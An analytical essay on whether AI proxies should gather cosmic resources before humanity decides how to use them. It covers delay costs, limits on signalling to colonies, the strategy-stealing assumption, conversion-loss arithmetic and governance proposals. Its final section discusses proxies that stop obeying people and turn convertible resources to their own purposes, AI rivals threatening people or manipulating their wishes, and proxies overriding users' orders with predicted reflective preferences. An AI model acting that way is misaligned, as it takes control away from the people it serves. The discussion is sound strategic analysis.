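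Bostrom nevertheless concludes that people who want to maximise the total number of good lives should care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect would last years or decades. Reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord estimates that the reachable volume takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1 per cent, which would justify an even longer delay. By his reckoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the result by just one part in 5 billion. Christiano also considers decades negligible beside astronomical time.

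For example, a 33-year conversion before the first launch would put about a hundred of 20 billion galaxies out of reach. Stars would also burn for another 33 years, but that loss is smaller. Each year, a star like the Sun uses about one part in 10¹¹ of its hydrogen's fusion energy, which is less than a tenth of the fraction of galaxies that moves out of reach.

This reasoning depends on caring about the total. Bostrom also considers people who think what matters is the welfare of those who exist already or will exist anyway. They have a stronger reason to hurry, because many people now alive could die before advanced technology can extend their lives. For them, 33 years is a large part of what is at stake. The proxy could meet some of this need by converting a little of the stock early, since keeping the present population alive and comfortable would take very little of a star's output.

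### Races

If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a year of waiting loses much more than one part in 5 billion.

The danger is greatest early on, while everyone's industry is still growing. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, a rival that kept doubling annually during someone else's 33-year conversion would grow by a factor of more than eight billion, unless it ran out of material first. It could then claim most of the solar system before the conversion finished. Rules could reduce the danger, and *How to make the future better* lists the ability to grab unowned resources in the solar system among the reasons to work on space governance.

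In a race to other galaxies, a small advantage in speed is more useful than a head start of decades. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe at 80 per cent of light speed would take around 3 million years to get there. A second probe that left 30 years later would overtake it by travelling one part in 100,000 faster. A group that waited for better engines could therefore win the race, provided that the first group to launch did not use its control of the Sun's energy to stop everyone else.

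Distant aliens are a weaker reason to hurry. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models civilisations that start far apart and expand until they meet. If one starts late, the boundary between them moves towards the latecomer by half the distance it would have covered in the lost time. A 30-year delay would therefore move a boundary billions of light-years away by no more than 15 light-years. Olson finds that almost any plausible sighting of such a civilisation would mean some limit on humanity's own expansion, but a delay of a few decades would hardly change where that limit fell.

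### When colonies can no longer talk to home

If people launch probes before choosing a goal, they may want to send the decision on later. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how much conversation is possible. Olson treats the distance that light can still travel, which he puts at 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget. A craft that travels to a galaxy at distance *R* with average speed *v* (as a fraction of light speed) uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, because that is how far light could have gone in the meantime. Each message between the colony and home then uses up another *R*. The greatest distance that allows *n* messages is therefore

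*Rₙ* = *vD*/(1 + *vn*).

The share of all colonies within that distance is 1/(1 + *vn*)³.

| Average speed of expansion | Colonies that can report home | Colonies that can report and get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of light speed | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% |
| 80% | 17% | 6% |
| Close to 100% | 13% | 4% |

The people at home would never find out what happened in most of the places they had settled. Olson notes that this weakens Bostrom's argument that an agent with purely local goals would still want distant matter to help it calculate or defend itself. A colony that can't signal home can't help with either, so at the highest speeds seven-eighths of all colonies would be worthless to such an agent.

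Sending instructions outwards is much easier, because the colony doesn't have to report first and the message travels faster than the craft. Even craft averaging 99 per cent of light speed would fall about 170 million light-years short of the furthest galaxy that light could reach. People could therefore deliberate for 100 million years and still send their decision to every galaxy their probes could reach. If they deliberated for a billion years, about a seventh of the colonies would be too far away for any message to reach.

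The more immediate difficulty is that the probe may act before the message arrives. A message overtakes the probe only if it leaves within

*R*(1/*v* − 1)

years of the launch, with *R* in light-years. For a probe heading to Andromeda at 99 per cent of light speed, people have about 25,000 years. For one heading to a star 100 light-years away they have only one year. A self-replicating probe could have taken a nearby planetary system apart long before anyone had decided whether to keep it.

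### Probes that wait or decide for themselves

One remedy is to program the probes to wait. On arrival, each could build just enough to maintain itself and receive messages, leaving the rest of the galaxy as it was. The stars would keep burning, but at the Sun's rate they would use only about 0.1 per cent of the energy in their hydrogen over 100 million years.

Waiting probes are vulnerable in a race because they have built almost nothing, and a rival that builds at full speed could soon overpower them. They would also have to keep serving their original purpose for a very long time. Ord warns that a civilisation's values could drift over billions of years until its original aims failed, and a probe's programming could drift too. The probes would have to recognise genuine instructions, and whoever controlled the transmitter at home would control them all.

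Distant colonies could not ask home for much clarification either. The nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group is about 6 million light-years away, and Olson calculates that a colony there could exchange about 2,770 messages with home before cosmic expansion cut it off. A colony in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange only about 70, and each would take hundreds of millions of years to arrive. Expansion also stretches delays, by about sixfold for a galaxy that light takes 30 billion years to reach, so a decision sent from home 30 years late would arrive there about 180 years late.

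The other remedy is to send deliberators with the probe. Weight would not prevent this. Armstrong and Sandberg give their probes a 30-gram payload and estimate that the connections in a human brain would take up about 100 terabytes. At the density of DNA, one gram could store more than a million brains. In the densest form they can reasonably imagine, a diamond whose two kinds of carbon atom stand for 0 and 1, one gram could store the brains of everyone in Britain and about all the world's data. If people ever learn to run such copies on a computer, each galaxy could have its own deliberators, who would know what was there.

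But these assemblies would make billions of separate decisions, and most of them could never communicate with each other. Some might choose things that the people at home would find horrifying. The separation would also keep a mistake at home from affecting everyone, and Ord notes that after about 150 billion years a disaster in one group of galaxies could not spread to the others. Somebody has to choose before launch whose minds to send and how they should settle disagreements, and those choices could shape the outcome as much as the choice of goal.

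Without a rival, people could avoid these problems by delaying the launch. If they deliberated at home for ten thousand years, they would lose about two millionths of the reachable galaxies. Sending probes early makes sense mainly when somebody else would otherwise get there first, which is also when it is riskiest for a probe to wait for instructions.

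## What conversion losses do to humanity's share of influence

Conversion losses leave people with less matter and energy to use. If people have a rival, the losses could also reduce their share of influence over the long-run future, which they hoped to protect by gathering resources early.

### The argument in premises

The case for gathering first and deciding later has three premises:

1. AI proxies can gather resources as effectively as any rival that starts with the same amount.
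2. The resources stay convertible, so people can turn them to a new use with little loss.
3. People later choose a use, and the proxies carry out the choice.

If all three hold, people who start with 99 per cent of the world's resources should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

The first premise is the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano takes the 99 per cent figure from a theorem in AI researcher Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). The theorem is about a game in which players compete for a fixed total under rules that treat every player alike. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the players. The other 99 per cent can split into 99 groups, each as big as the AI's, and each group can copy the AI's strategy. Every group then expects to win as much as the AI does, so together they expect 99 per cent of the total.

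Smaller majorities have a weaker guarantee. A commenter pointed out that a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players may be unable to secure more than half the total. Taylor also notes that copying is harder in practice, because the best way to gather resources depends on the gatherer's location.

The theorem requires that equal actions bring equal rewards, and conversion losses can break this condition. For example, two groups could gather identical machines, but one might be able to use them as they are while the other has to rebuild them.

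| Loss | Premise it weakens | Does a rival bear it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting and sorting raw material for the first time | 2 | Yes |
| Free energy spent on gathering | 2 | Yes, if it gathers in the same way |
| Taking finished equipment apart and rebuilding it | 2 | Only for equipment that its goal has no use for |
| Output spent on stores and spare factories instead of growth | 1 | Perhaps a little |
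| Probes that wait for orders before building | 1 | No |
| Colonies too far away for later instructions to reach | 3 | No, because its goal can travel with the probe |

Conversion losses change humanity's share of influence only if some parties lose a larger fraction than others. If people hold 99 units and a rival holds one, and both lose half in conversion, the total falls to 50 units, but people hold 49.5 of them, which is still 99 per cent.

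### One-off losses

A simple formula, offered here as an illustration, shows how much an unequal loss matters. Let people start with a share *h* of all resources and a rival with the rest. People keep a fraction *Y* of their stock's usefulness after conversion, and the rival keeps *Z*. People's final share is then

*hY* / (*hY* + (1 − *h*)*Z*).

Only the ratio *Y*/*Z* matters. Someone who starts with 99 times as much as a rival and loses half of it, while the rival loses nothing, still has 49.5 times as much, or about 98 per cent of the total.

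| Starting share | *Y*/*Z* = 0.95 | *Y*/*Z* = 0.5 | *Y*/*Z* = 0.1 | *Y*/*Z* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.9% | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

A group that starts with a large majority can keep it despite heavy conversion losses. Six steps at 80 per cent efficiency each give a total yield of about 26 per cent. Against a rival that lost nothing, that yield would reduce people's share from 99 per cent to 96 per cent, but from an even start it would leave them with 21 per cent.

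Christiano gives an example with similar arithmetic, but about spending rather than conversion. If people hold 99 per cent of resources and use only a tenth of their share to influence the future, while an AI uses all of its 1 per cent, the AI might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage and suggests that a majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the potential value of the universe.

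The disagreement is partly about whether shares are the right thing to measure. Someone who holds 99 per cent of the resources and loses half of them in conversion keeps nearly all the influence, but can build only half as much. That matters little to people who want comfortable lives for a fixed population, but people who want as many good lives as possible would lose about half of what they care about, whether or not there is a rival.

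### Losses that slow growth

A handicap does more damage if it slows growth. Suppose a proxy puts 5 per cent of its output into stores of rare elements while a rival puts everything into more factories. The proxy's stock then doubles 38 times while the rival's doubles 40 times, so the ratio of the rival's stock to the proxy's grows by a factor of 2², or four. In general, if the rival's stock doubles *n* times and the proxy's doubles a fraction *f* fewer times, the ratio grows by a factor of 2^(*fn*).

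| Fewer doublings | Rival's gain over 40 doublings | People's share, starting at 99% | People's share, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 times | 98.7% | 43% |
| 5% | 4 times | 96% | 20% |
| 10% | 16 times | 86% | 6% |
| 20% | 256 times | 28% | 0.4% |

Humanity's present energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's entire output, so a race within the solar system could plausibly last forty doublings.

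A proxy can avoid most of this handicap by waiting until late to build the stores, because three-quarters of everything it will ever own appears in the last two doublings. If it diverted 5 per cent of output only during those doublings, it could store nearly as much, and the rival would gain only about 7 per cent.

If each party keeps whatever it reaches first, the gap between them compounds until the free material runs out, and then becomes permanent. If they have divided the material beforehand, the slower party fills its own part later but ends up with just as much. With one doubling a year and a 5 per cent handicap, it would finish about two years late.

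### Whether a rival can skip reconversion

An AI with a fixed goal could build for its final use from the start, which seems to give it an advantage. The usual reply is that instrumental convergence applies to that AI too. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online encyclopedia article, compares an AI that wants paperclips with one that wants diamonds. Their finished products may have no element in common, but both AIs need energy, and the most efficient way to transport it probably does not depend on which product they want.

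The paperclip maker would therefore spend most of the race building power stations, launchers and factories. A rival that made paperclips from the start would have fewer factories and fall behind. At the end, the paperclip maker too would have equipment that it did not want for its own sake, and would have to melt it down.

Suppose that when growth stops, 15 per cent of each side's material is in general-purpose equipment and the rest is still raw. If equipment keeps 74 per cent of its usefulness when rebuilt, each side's stock loses about 4 per cent of its usefulness and the shares do not change. But suppose people's proxy has also turned another 30 per cent of its material into things nobody turns out to want. People's stock then keeps 88 per cent of its usefulness and the rival's keeps 96 per cent, so if the two sides started equal, people end up with a 48 per cent share. The proxy could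 have avoided this loss by leaving spare material raw until people decided how to use it.

The reply has limits, which Arbital states. Convergence is a claim about most goals, so some will be exceptions, and it is more reliable for broad strategies than for narrow ones. "Acquire resources" is hard to improve on, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" probably has a better alternative. Building general-purpose equipment is somewhere in between. It helps with nearly every goal but may not be the best plan for each, because a rival might do better with machines designed for one product.

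The hardest case is one in which goals diverge early. An AI that wants computers or solar collectors could grow by building the things it wants, and would have nothing to convert at the end. People who had kept their spare material raw would still lose only the 4 per cent, and if they had started even with the AI, they would end up with 49 per cent.

A goal that needs one particular element causes more trouble. An AI that wanted diamond would go straight to sources of carbon. A proxy that had spent the same years on Mercury would own mostly iron, which takes far too much energy to turn into carbon in bulk. The two would still use similar power stations and factories, but mine in different places. If the people behind the proxy later wanted diamond too, the best sources might already be gone. A proxy can guard against this by claiming varied materials, but it will then get less of any one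 material than a specialist does.

People also want to protect particular things. Arbital gives the example of an oak tree that matters so much to its owner that they will not cut it down for wood, even if doing so would serve most of their other goals. In the long run, sparing the Earth gives up very little, since it receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. But at the start of the race, nearly all industry is on the Earth. If people let their proxies put solar panels on only a twentieth of the land, a rival that covered all of it could have 20 times the solar power, a lead of more than four doublings.

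Christiano raises the related problem that people need a habitable planet while they work out what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten them with an engineered plague or destroy ecosystems they rely on. But machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so it is unclear which side would be more fragile.

Instrumental convergence therefore answers the worry about rebuilding equipment well, since most rivals would have to rebuild theirs too, but it is a poor answer when people's values stop them from growing as fast as they could.

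### Values that hold back growth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up this second problem in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He assumes that people have solved the technical problem of alignment and that AI does the work, and asks whether good values could still lose.

Carlsmith distinguishes two dangers. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off, as when rivals burn huge amounts of fuel to reach the same galaxies. They would all prefer to go slower, so they have a reason to agree to do so, and better technology may help them keep the agreement. In the second, one side's values put it at a disadvantage, and the other side has no reason to stop.

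The clearest example is a value system that Carlsmith compares to locusts. Agents with these values want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maker would find this wasteful and might agree to a limit, but locusts would not, because they want to burn resources. They also never need to convert anything to another use.

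Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps. People may refuse to lie or steal, or to use methods that cause great suffering. They may put effort into keeping their values from drifting, or stop to reflect when a less cautious rival would act. In answer to a question, Carlsmith conceded that the locust example is slightly unfair, since it picks the worst opponent from all possible value systems. The strategy-stealing assumption only has to hold against rivals that somebody might actually create.

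Locusts may also be less of a threat than they first appear. People's probes could burn fuel just as fast while they were still competing for new galaxies, and save the rest once the frontier had moved on. A probe already has to carry navigation data and factory designs, so an instruction to obey later orders would add almost nothing to its weight. Because only a limited region is reachable, the lead from a small difference in speed can't grow forever. Nobody gains by burning the last galaxies in range, since there is nowhere further to go.

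This works only if people can keep what they reach. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80 per cent chance that space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding resources takes far less than capturing them. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter reasoned that distance makes attacks slow and resource-intensive, so whoever arrives first can defend a place with a small share of its resources. The commenter also gave a counterargument, that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge fast enough. A Dyson swarm made of thin film could well have this weakness. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about a kind of warfare nobody has ever seen.

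Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever holds them at the start could keep them indefinitely. People could then convert their share slowly without losing any of it to a rival. But the first claims would matter far more, and one commenter worried that a race to launch probes would disadvantage people who want to reflect. A launch may also be impossible to undo. Another commenter noted that nobody could stop a settlement that caused terrible suffering if defence is easy, though distant settlements may end up at war if attack is easy.

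Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. But this frightens him, because whoever enforced the limits would need enormous power and might use it badly or stop all further progress.

In the talk, Carlsmith also expresses some doubt about the convertibility claim. He is unsure whether people at technological maturity could shape the world like clay, as futurists often assume, and whether people should want this to be true.

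### Slowing the race instead

A group can also keep its share of influence without copying its rivals. Christiano notes that a large majority could stop a minority from doing something harmful. It could also agree on rules that make speed less important.

This is closer to MacAskill's approach in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays published by Forethought. MacAskill thinks people should act as though they have almost no idea what the best possible futures look like. He therefore proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best outcome. There, the risk of extinction would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. Convertible resources would help, but the definition is mostly about institutions.

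One essay in the series, *How to make the future better*, suggests delaying large-scale extraction of resources from space. Countries could ban some claims or require approval from several governments. They could also agree on limits that start only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. A new treaty might require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Few people would object to this now because they think such travel is far off.

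The essay also recommends giving major laws an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Expiry dates suit rules on space resources especially well, since MacAskill thinks people are not yet wise enough to decide how those resources should be used.

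Rules like these would protect the first premise by making a slow, flexible proxy less of a handicap. They would be difficult to enforce, because a country that secretly broke a limit on AI development could pull ahead very quickly. But MacAskill thinks that rivals would probably notice, and that leaders who already hold power have reason to avoid sudden upheaval.

### What convertibility cannot supply

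People could hold 99 per cent of all matter in a perfectly convertible form and still lose their influence, because the third premise depends on who controls the proxies. Christiano considers a failure to align AI the most important way strategy-stealing could break down. Proxies that stopped obeying people could use convertible resources just as well for their own purposes.

Even aligned proxies may face a conflict between obedience and success. Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that correctly understands their goals and pursues them directly, especially if a rival is exploiting the mistakes. Christiano answered that the proxy should follow what its users would prefer on reflection, which would include staying in control. Another commenter, riceissa, doubted that this settles the matter, because people often change their minds when they reflect.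 A proxy that acted on their reflective preferences might therefore displease the people giving it orders. Those people also decide less for themselves as the proxy relies more on its own prediction of their final view.

A rival could also manipulate people instead of taking their resources. If proxies do whatever their owners want, changing what the owners want is as useful to the rival as taking the proxies. People's share in the formula would stay the same. Christiano points out that people could protect themselves by cutting off contact with anyone who might manipulate them, but many would find that too great a sacrifice.

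Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how advanced AI might keep a set of instructions in force for a very long time. The AI's owners would train it to uphold a constitution and would store copies of it in several places. They could later reload the original to check whether newer systems still followed the same goals. This could in principle keep proxies faithful to an instruction such as "wait for a fair decision, then carry it out", but it would work equally well for a dictator who wanted to fix the decision in advance. The essay adds that a ruler could design future citizens to approve of the regime, so people might appear to choose freely at the end and still have no real choice.

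Shares of resources are also a poor guide to influence when someone can make threats. In one of Christiano's examples, a group with 1 per cent of the world's resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy because it has far more to lose.

Physics cannot determine who counts as "people", either. The formula treats them as a single holder, but the 99 per cent could belong to everyone or to one company's board. *How to make the future better* argues that whoever builds superintelligence may have to decide whose instructions it follows, and that the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final word. If the technology were powerful enough, that board could end up deciding for the whole world.

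Here waiting may be a mistake. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. It imagines the United States and China each with an even chance of gaining control of 10,000 units of resources, while the loser gets one. If each side values resources by their logarithm, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same, this gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed

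√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units.

An even split would give each side 5,000, so both should much prefer it. Both would still accept it unless one side had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning, in which case that side would do better to refuse.

Forethought suggests that the two sides enforce the deal by growing in proportion and punishing small violations before they become decisive. That would work only if each side could see what the other was building and no single violation could give either side an outright win. Forethought considers agreements of this kind between major powers the most promising of the early deals it discusses, but also the hardest to achieve.

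Convertibility would make such a deal easier, because the two sides could divide matter and sunlight without agreeing on what either would use them for. Each side would still have to decide which of its own people get a say.
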